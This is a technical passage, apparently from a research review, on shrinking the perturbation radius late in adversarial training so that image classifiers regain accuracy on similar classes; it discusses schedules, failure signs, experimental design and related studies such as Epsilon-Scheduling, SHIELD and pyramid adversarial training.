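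Another option is to start shrinking the radius at epoch 150 but delay the second learning-rate cut until epoch 190, when the radius is almost at its final value. This keeps the full radius for longer and leaves about 4% of the total for the decay. A learning rate above 0.01 would speed up relearning but also move the weights that make the network robust. Nobody appears to have established the best combination, so it needs tuning on validation images.

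**Final radius.** Zero is the simplest choice and gives fine features the most influence, but it removes all direct pressure to stay robust. Another option is half the smallest class separation, where balls around different classes no longer overlap, but this value is often too large to be useful. On CIFAR-10, half the measured ℓ∞ separation is 27/255, more than three times the usual starting radius, so following this rule would mean no decay. For the German traffic signs in the ℓ2 norm, half the separation is 0.45, barely below the usual starting radius of 0.5.

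A small positive final radius, such as 1/255, is a reasonable compromise, because even small fixed radii visibly affected Lunk and colleagues' networks while reducing clean accuracy only slightly. Theorems about vanishing radii, such as those in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, don't determine which value to use, because they apply to the best possible classifier rather than a trained network.

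**Attack step size.** The step should shrink with the radius. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) uses a step of ε/4, so ten steps cover 2.5ε, enough to cross the ball. Mądry and colleagues use the same ratio, with a step of two levels and a radius of eight. If the step stayed at two levels while the radius fell to one, clipping would leave each value at exactly plus or minus one level after every step, and the attack could reach only the corners of the cube. This may do little harm when the ball is tiny, since the loss inside it is close to linear, but scaling the step avoids the problem. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* also notes that the inner maximization gets easier as the ball shrinks, so fewer steps may be enough toward the end.

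### The three classes under annealing

In the example with class A at 0, B at 1.00 and C at 1.04, suppose the radius falls from 0.1 to zero. At the start of the decay, the classifier separates A from the other two and gives B and C one half each. To see when it starts to tell them apart, let the log-odds between B and C be even at 1.02 and change at a constant rate k. An attack of size ε leaves the correct class with log-odds of k(0.02 − ε), so the worst-case loss on B and C is

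log(1 + e^(−k(0.02 − ε)))

At k = 0, where the classes have merged, the derivative of this loss with respect to k is −(0.02 − ε)/2. It is negative when ε < 0.02, and training then pushes the classes apart.

| Radius | Change in loss per unit of k | Value of k needed for 99% confidence under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.040 | Impossible |
| 0.04 | +0.010 | Impossible |
| 0.02 | 0 | Impossible |
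| 0.01 | −0.005 | 460 |
| 0 | −0.010 | 230 |

Most of the decay therefore does nothing to separate B and C. Training starts to push them apart only once the radius falls below 0.02, half the class separation, and the push is weak at first. Stopping at 0.02 is a poor choice here because the push is still zero. If the decay takes 50 epochs, the radius is below 0.02 for the last 10 under a linear schedule and for about the last 15 under a cosine schedule.

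The boundary between A and B has the opposite problem. At a radius of 0.1, a low worst-case loss requires this boundary to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. At a radius of zero, the loss depends only on the predictions at 0, 1.00 and 1.04. Moving the boundary to 0.95 would then not increase the loss, although an attack of 0.06 could push B across it.

The boundary may stay near 0.5 because the classifier is already confident that the examples at 1.00 and 1.04 don't belong to A, so they produce almost no gradient that would move it. Gradient descent may also help keep it there. For linear classifiers on separable data, long training by gradient descent with cross-entropy approaches the boundary farthest from the closest examples, which here is 0.5. This isn't guaranteed for deep networks, and the weight changes that separate B from C can also alter the output between A and B.

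Ordinary training finds both boundaries in this example, so the example shows how a lost distinction can return but not why one would start with a large radius. The dataset of Tsipras and colleagues is a harder case, because adversarial training at a radius of 0.06 makes a linear classifier ignore the 10,000 weak features. Once the radius falls below 0.03, the weak features point to the correct class even after an attack, and the classifier starts to use them again. Training at radius zero until clean accuracy reaches 99.9% lowers robust accuracy at 0.06 from 95% to at most 1.9%. Annealing brings back every feature that still points to the correct class under the current attack, including those that a larger attack can reverse.

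### Signs of failure

If the decay begins too early or the network trains too long at small radii, it loses robustness. Robust accuracy at the starting radius then keeps falling after clean accuracy on the close classes has stopped rising. Measuring both accuracies after every epoch of the decay shows where to stop. Geras and Sutton similarly found that many epochs at very low noise raised the test error again.

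Dropping the radius to zero at once is the extreme case, and it amounts to fine-tuning a robust network on unperturbed images. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, did this one layer at a time. For each layer, they estimated how much the loss on adversarial images could rise if the layer's weights changed by up to 10% of their length. They then fine-tuned only the layer with the smallest rise and blended the old and new weights:

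θ = (1 − α) · θ_robust + α · θ_tuned

In an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, every version of fine-tuning tested raised clean accuracy, but only tuning the layer least critical to robustness preserved robustness. Across several networks and datasets, the method improved clean accuracy by around 1.5 percentage points without lowering robust accuracy. When annealing the radius, one could likewise freeze the layers on which robustness depends most, or blend the final weights with those from time T₁. But freezing most of the network limits what it can relearn, so further training may not separate classes that have merged completely.

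*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) uses a different safeguard when adapting a robust CIFAR-100 network to CIFAR-10. All weights may change, but a penalty keeps the network's internal features close to those of the original. This preserved the original's robustness, and clean accuracy was comparable to that of a network built on ordinary features. During annealing, the network at time T₁ could serve as the original. The penalty would need careful tuning, because features that are identical for B and C have to change.

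If the decay begins too late or the learning rate is too low, the classes stay merged. Robust accuracy, clean accuracy on the pair, the confusion matrix and the pairwise score from the earlier diagnosis then look much as they did at T₁. The training loss doesn't help detect this, because it falls whenever the radius falls, even with frozen weights, as a smaller ball contains fewer high-loss points. Continuing for a few epochs at radius zero with a higher learning rate can show whether the network needed more training. If the pair remains merged, the cause may be a shortage of data or a problem with the labels instead of the radius.

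If the training attack fails, high clean accuracy can make the radius schedule look successful. In the experiments reported in *SORA*, another fast method, MultiGrad, reached 74.9% clean accuracy after training at 16/255, seven points more than SORA, but its accuracy under ten PGD steps was zero. Testing robust accuracy with a stronger attack before the radius starts to shrink rules out such a failure.

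The rule for choosing a checkpoint can also undo the annealing. The 200-epoch recipe keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on validation images, which under annealing will often be one from before the radius decay. A better rule is to set a minimum robust accuracy in advance and, among the checkpoints above it, keep the one with the highest clean accuracy on the close pairs.

### One radius and one shape for all examples

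Annealing lowers the radius around every example, including those that never conflicted with another class. In the three-class example, A is 1.00 away from B and could keep a radius of 0.1 throughout training. A method that fits the radius to each example could shrink only the balls around B and C.

Shrinking the radius also leaves the shape of the ball unchanged. In the example with two Gaussian features, the adversary can move the narrow feature ten times as far as the broad one at any radius, relative to each feature's spread. A radius small enough to make the narrow feature safe to use therefore gives the broad one almost no adversarial training.

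### How to test whether annealing helps

Geras and Sutton suggest that, before trying a schedule, researchers check whether the choice of fixed noise level makes much difference, which takes little compute. On product reviews, test error varied only from 13.6% to 13.9% across fixed levels, and scheduling gained just 0.2 percentage points. The equivalent check for adversarial training is to train networks at a few fixed radii. If accuracy on the close pairs hardly depends on the radius, annealing can recover little accuracy.

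A full test also needs a suitable dataset. CIFAR-10 makes comparison with other work easy, but the balls around its training images don't overlap at 8/255, so an improvement there would not show that annealing resolves overlap. The German traffic signs have overlapping balls at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The photographs of 200 bird species are another candidate, since fixed-radius training more than halved clean accuracy on them.

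1. Choose the close pairs before training any annealed network, from a nearest-neighbor search or from the confusion matrix of a fixed-radius network on validation images. Picking the pairs that improved most afterwards would exaggerate the benefit.
2. Give every method the same architecture, data, amount of computation and effort in tuning. With ten PGD steps, each image takes 11 gradient computations per epoch. If the radius is zero for the last 20 of 200 epochs, annealing needs about 9% fewer than fixed-radius training, and the comparison should account for this.
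3. Train the comparison networks in the table below, each with at least three random seeds.
4. Measure clean accuracy overall and on the close pairs, and the pairwise score.
5. Measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack at several radii, for example 2, 4, 8 and 12 levels. An annealed network may keep its robustness to small attacks and lose it at the starting radius, and a single test radius would hide one or the other.

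| Comparison network | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the starting radius | Does annealing recover any accuracy on close pairs? |
| Fixed at several smaller radii | Would a smaller radius throughout do as well? |
| A separate radius for each example | Is it better to shrink only some of the balls? |
| Starting radius until T₁, then zero | Does the gradual decay matter? |
| The same radii in random order | Does the order matter? |
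| Half unperturbed, half attacked images | Would any extra training on unperturbed images do as well? |

The comparison with smaller fixed radii matters most, because almost any weakening of the attack raises clean accuracy. Mixing unperturbed images into training is a similarly easy way to trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy slightly and usually lowered robust accuracy roughly in proportion.

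Instance adaptive training can serve as the per-example method, but its extra attacks make it harder to give each method the same amount of computation. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a method that needs less computation. It attacks every image once at the full radius and calculates how much of the perturbation lies along the data manifold. In each batch, it trains on the attacked versions of the half of the images where this amount is largest, and on the original versions of the rest. Because each radius is either zero or the maximum, no image needs a second attack.

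A small difference in accuracy on a single pair of classes is weak evidence that annealing the radius helps. With 1,000 test images per class and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error for a pair is about 0.9 percentage points, and about 1.3 for the difference between two networks if their errors are independent. An improvement of two points on cats and dogs in one run could therefore be due to chance. The evidence for annealing would be convincing if, over several runs and pairs, the annealed networks were more accurate on close classes than every comparison network with the same robust accuracy.

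## Experiments that change the radius during training

A search of research papers found no controlled experiment that shrinks the perturbation radius late in training and measures accuracy on close classes, so the evidence on this approach is indirect. Most published schedules raise the radius, and the one direct test of a falling radius had a different purpose. Studies that switch from robust to ordinary training are also relevant, because the switch in effect drops the radius to zero at once.

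### Raising the radius while fine-tuning a pretrained network

Robust fine-tuning takes a network already trained on a large image collection and adapts it to a new dataset with adversarial training, usually at the full radius from the first epoch. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) found that this works badly when the original network had only ordinary training. For the two networks they examined at many radii, adversarial fine-tuning at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 gave clean accuracy at least 10 percentage points lower than ordinary fine-tuning did.

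Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, is a radius warm-up with a delay. If ε_g is the target radius and the rise lasts from epoch T₁ to epoch T₂, then

ε(t) = 0 for t < T₁

ε(t) = ε_g · (t − T₁)/(T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂

ε(t) = ε_g for t ≥ T₂

The network trained on unperturbed images until epoch T₁ = 12, with a rising radius until epoch T₂ = 37, and at the full radius for the rest of the 50 epochs.

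The experiments cover six pretrained networks and five datasets. Four datasets consist of similar categories, such as aircraft variants or dog breeds, while Caltech-256 contains a wide variety of objects. The table shows results for Swin, a vision transformer, with a target radius of 4/255. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a ten-step attack at that radius.

| Dataset | Clean, fixed | Clean, scheduled | Robust, fixed | Robust, scheduled |
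|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (100 variants) | 7.7% | 73.8% | 4.8% | 32.0% |
| Cars (196 models) | 60.2% | 84.7% | 29.7% | 43.2% |
| Birds (200 species) | 72.3% | 82.3% | 41.9% | 41.6% |
| Dogs (120 breeds) | 61.9% | 72.7% | 26.9% | 24.3% |
| Caltech-256 (257 categories) | 80.0% | 85.4% | 57.2% | 56.4% |

The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset at both 4/255 and 8/255. It raised robust accuracy in 21 combinations at 4/255 and in 27 at 8/255.

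A radius of 4/255 does not make the aircraft variants impossible to distinguish, because both methods end at that radius and the scheduled network can tell most of the variants apart. The fixed-radius network had hardly begun to learn the distinctions. Its validation accuracy first passed 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. The length of this delay correlated strongly with the loss in clean accuracy, which was worst on Aircraft and mildest on Caltech-256, a pattern that could also suggest merged classes.

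The results on bird photographs support the same conclusion. At 8/255, a 50-layer network reached 30.9% clean accuracy with a fixed radius and 59.5% with the schedule, while robust accuracy stayed between 8% and 9%. The setups differ, but a slow start may also explain much of the clean accuracy that Redgrave and Czajka lost with fixed-radius training on similar photographs. A test of annealing on such data needs a comparison network trained with radius warm-up. Otherwise, annealing could look successful only because the falling radius finally lets the network learn the task.

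### Expected robustness

Ngnawé and colleagues also propose a measure that covers all radii up to the target. Expected robustness is the average accuracy when the attack radius is equally likely to take any value from zero to ε_g:

expected robustness = (1/ε_g) ∫₀^ε_g Acc(r) dr

Here Acc(r) is the accuracy under attack at radius r. On the dog breeds, the scheduled Swin network is 2.6 points less robust than the fixed-radius one at 4/255, but its expected robustness is higher (48.5% versus 44.2%). Expected robustness was higher with the schedule in all 30 combinations at both target radii.

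This measure suits annealing because it covers the whole range of radii, but it can hide a loss of accuracy at some of them. In the dog example, both scores are almost exactly the average of clean accuracy and robust accuracy at the full radius, so a one-point gain in either accuracy offsets a one-point loss in the other. Training with a smaller fixed radius could also raise the score, so a higher score would not show that annealing is the better method.

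### Why large radii stall early training

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* gives a reason for the slow start. Its simplest illustration has a single weight θ, an example at x = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^(θx)), so training should make θ negative. When θ is negative, the adversary maximizes the loss by moving the example to 1 − ε, which gives log(1 + e^(θ(1 − ε))). As θ decreases from 0, this loss initially falls at a rate of (1 − ε)/2. The rate is 0.5 without an adversary, 0.2 at ε = 0.6 and −0.1 at ε = 1.2, where the loss rises instead. The best weight is then zero, so the model gives the same output for every input.

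For linear classifiers with several classes, the paper proves that a sufficiently large radius always has this effect. The proof does not extend to deep networks, but the CIFAR-10 experiments show a similar pattern. During the first 2,000 weight updates, networks trained at large radii had small gradients and stayed close to their random starting weights, while networks trained at small radii moved away quickly.

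Raising the radius linearly from zero to 8/255 lowered error compared with training at a fixed radius of 8/255, but which error fell more depended on the network. For a VGG network, an older convolutional design, clean error fell from 28.3% to 23.6%, while error under a 100-step attack barely changed (58.2% to 57.7%). For an 18-layer residual network, clean error stayed near 18.6% and error under attack fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

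The paper also tests a periodic schedule, which returns the radius to its low starting value after epochs 100 and 150 and then raises it again. The method saves a network only at the end of each rise and combines the predictions of the three saved networks. The results therefore don't show what happens when the radius is low, so they don't test annealing.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* had the clearest success with a rising radius, on MNIST. Training at a fixed radius stopped working above about 0.35. Raising the radius gradually produced a network with 98% clean accuracy and 91% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.4, compared with 15% at that radius for a network trained at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, linear and exponential increases produced networks that either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

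A simpler two-stage method did work on CIFAR-10. Taking a network trained at radius 8/255 and training it for five more epochs at 16/255 raised its accuracy at 16/255 from 18% to 32%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 87% to 75%.

The same paper shows how a schedule can produce misleading results. An MNIST network trained with a radius that rose to 0.5 had 80% accuracy against the attack used in training. At that radius the adversary can turn every pixel the same gray, so no classifier should do better than guessing. Stronger attacks lowered its accuracy to between 14% and 20%. The network trained with a radius that rose to 0.4 passed the same checks.

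Elsewhere, warm-up has had mixed results, even for its intended purpose. Ngnawé and colleagues cite earlier work in which it helped vision transformers trained from scratch but gave residual networks little benefit. *FrameShield* (2025), which trains a detector of unusual events in video, raised the radius from 0.1/255 to 2/255 and found no significant improvement over a fixed radius.

### Ramp-up in certified training

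Certified training aims to produce networks whose robustness a program can prove. One common method, interval bound propagation, replaces each input value with an interval and calculates how wide the intervals become after each layer. If r is the list of half-widths going into a layer with weights W, the half-widths coming out are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. With 100 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and half-widths of 0.03, each output has a half-width of 0.3. A second such layer increases it to 3. The calculation assumes that the worst cases all occur together, so the intervals can be much wider than the changes an adversary could cause.

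Starting with narrow intervals keeps these bounds manageable. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) describes a schedule that begins with several epochs at radius zero. The radius then rises exponentially for the first quarter of the increase and linearly after that, so it stays small for longer.

Certified training still lowers clean accuracy. De Palma (2026) explains in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the best recent methods train on a mixture of two estimates of the worst case, one from an attack and one from the bounds. The attack finds a real failure but may miss worse ones, while the bounds cover every possible failure and some impossible ones. Ramp-up in certified training thus addresses a problem with the bounds that ordinary adversarial training does not have, and it provides little evidence about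 whether annealing can separate close classes.

### Why an easier start does not rule out a late decrease

The argument for warm-up concerns networks that have not yet learned the task, so it does not apply to a network that has already trained at the full radius.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* contains an argument for lowering the radius at the end of training. In the one-weight example, the slope of the loss jumps by ε at θ = 0. For deep networks, the paper proves a limit on how abruptly the gradient can change between nearby weights, and this limit also grows with ε. In the last 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, the gradients were close to zero in ordinary training but remained large at large radii, so the weights kept moving back and forth. A smaller radius should let the weights settle, but they would settle at a solution for that smaller radius. The paper did not test whether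 such a solution stays robust at the larger one.

A small ball lies inside a larger ball around the same image, so any classifier that is correct throughout the larger ball is also correct throughout the smaller one. Raising the radius therefore narrows the set of acceptable classifiers, while lowering it widens the set. Ngnawé and colleagues found that jumping straight from radius zero to the target made validation accuracy collapse to its initial value, usually permanently. A sudden drop in the radius cannot cause the same shock, because shrinking the ball never raises a given network's worst-case loss.

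Lowering the radius is risky because training no longer keeps the network robust at the old radius, so the loss there can rise. By contrast, when *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* moved a network from a small radius to a larger one, the loss at the small radius stayed low along the straight line between the old and new weights.

Addepalli and colleagues increase the radius late in training instead of shrinking it. They also double the weight of the adversarial loss over the same period, so their results do not isolate the effect of the radius change.

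### What decays in SHIELD and Amata

Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, use the phrase "epsilon decay", but the radius in their method does not shrink as training goes on. SHIELD trains a network on a series of tasks with interval bounds. One version mixes two training images x_a and x_b into λx_a + (1 − λ)x_b, with λ between 0 and 1, and surrounds the mixture with a ball of radius

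ε′ = |2λ − 1| · ε

If ε is 8 levels, a mixture with λ = 0.9 gets a radius of 6.4, one with λ = 0.75 gets 4, and an equal mixture gets zero, so the radius shrinks with distance from the original images. During training on each task, the radius rises linearly from zero to its target by the midpoint and then stays there.

This makes SHIELD more like the methods that fit the radius to each example. With class B at 1.00 and class C at 1.04, a mixture at 1.02 would have a radius of zero. But the unmixed examples would keep the full radius, so their balls could still overlap.

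On a version of CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, adding the mixtures raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.9% to 63.1% and clean accuracy from 64.2% to 67.5%. The mixing and the smaller balls were introduced together, so this comparison does not show how much the smaller balls contributed. Krukowski and colleagues also varied how quickly the radius falls as the mixture becomes more even. Under AutoAttack, linear, quadratic and logarithmic versions scored between 62.9% and 63.9%, and a cosine version scored 58.9%. Each figure comes from a single run. None of these comparisons is evidence for or against shrinking the radius over time.

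*Amata* anneals the number of attack steps, not the radius. At epoch t of T, its attack takes

K_t = K_min + (K_max − K_min) · t/T

steps, each of size τ/K_t, where τ is a constant. With a minimum of 2 and a maximum of 10, the attack takes 6 steps halfway through training. The steps become smaller as their number grows, so the total distance they could cover stays the same, and the method always clips the result to the same radius ε. The search inside the ball becomes more thorough, but the ball does not change.

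### A direct test of a falling radius

Chiang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) lowered the radius over time in *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance*. Their goal was higher clean accuracy on ImageNet, not resistance to attacks. They trained a small vision transformer for 300 epochs on the sum of the losses on unperturbed and perturbed images. The perturbation was a single pattern shared by the whole dataset, built from large tiles, smaller tiles and individual pixels.

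The radius started at 8/255. From epoch 30 it fell linearly to 0.8/255. Chiang and colleagues argue that a large radius speeds up learning at first but later produces images too unlike real ones to be useful. The first claim seems to conflict with the finding that large radii stall early training. This may be because a pattern shared across images is a much weaker attack than one made for each image, and because the loss on unperturbed images keeps the network learning.

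The table shows clean accuracy with weak and strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops, color shifts and mixtures).

| Training | Weak augmentation | Strong augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.90% | 79.85% |
| Constant radius | 74.57% | 80.28% |
| Falling radius | 74.87% | 80.15% |

Accuracy was 0.30 points higher with the falling radius in one setting and 0.13 points lower in the other. With 50,000 validation images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.2 points, so neither difference is clear evidence of an effect. Chiang and colleagues say only that the schedule helps occasionally.

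Changing the radius during training was unlikely to have a large effect in this setup. With strong augmentation, constant radii from 2/255 to 12/255 all gave between 79.9% and 80.3%. A method this insensitive to the radius has little to gain from changing it, according to the check that Geras and Sutton suggest for noise schedules.

The experiment also differs from the proposed remedy in important ways. The decay starts after a tenth of training, not near the end. A shared pattern cannot push each cat image toward the nearest dog image, so it creates much less conflict between close classes than an ordinary attack. The networks also train on unperturbed images throughout, which preserves fine distinctions that annealing would otherwise have to recover. The paper doesn't report the final networks' accuracy under attack, so it is unclear how much a falling radius reduces robustness.

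### Ordinary fine-tuning after robust training

Hadi Salman and coauthors reported in 2020 that networks adversarially trained on ImageNet can reach higher clean accuracy on new image datasets than networks pretrained in the ordinary way. So features learned at a positive radius can be a good starting point for clean training. But the new dataset usually has different classes, so the result does not show that a network recovers distinctions it lost during adversarial training.

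Networks often lose their robustness during fine-tuning. *BIRD* (2025) describes this loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a network learned before. *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2022) compared 50-layer networks trained at different radii. The network trained at a radius of 0.1 coped best with corrupted ImageNet pictures, but it coped worst after fine-tuning on other tasks. The study tested corruptions such as noise and blur, not attacks, so the result is only indirect evidence about adversarial robustness.

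*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked robustness to attacks during fine-tuning with seven methods on five datasets. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. The paper attributes this to networks first reusing their pretrained features, which improves both clean and robust accuracy, and later learning features that predict the class but that an adversary can reverse. Methods that adjust only small parts of the network in or around its attention layers lost robustness slightly more slowly. If annealing the radius has a similar effect, the length of the final phase matters as much as its radius.

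Ngnawé and colleagues compared Epsilon-Scheduling with a fixed radius on four robustly pretrained networks. The schedule kept the radius at zero for 12 epochs before raising it again to 4/255. On the aircraft variants, the scheduled networks ended with clean accuracy 0.5 to 3.4 points higher than with a fixed radius, but robust accuracy 5.6 to 12.3 points lower. The trade-off was much better on Caltech-256, where a robust ConvNeXt network, for example, gained 2.7 points of clean accuracy and lost only 0.2 points of robust accuracy.

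These networks lost robustness on Aircraft even though they had 13 epochs at the full radius to regain it. An annealed network would have no such epochs, so it might also lose robustness. But the fixed-radius networks spent all 50 epochs at the full radius, so part of the difference may come from less adversarial training rather than from forgetting.

In theory, a network can stay robust through clean training if it changes little. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) considers a network with one hidden layer and inputs composed of a few underlying features. If adversarial pretraining has left each hidden unit responding to a single feature, and clean training then adjusts only the output weights, the network remains robust. This result is of limited use when classes have merged completely.

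Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer on the original dataset, which resembles annealing more closely. They used test accuracy to choose the blend of old and new weights, which may have slightly exaggerated their gain of about 1.5 percentage points. A gain of this size would close about a fifth of the average gap in clean accuracy that Bunzel found between robust and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.
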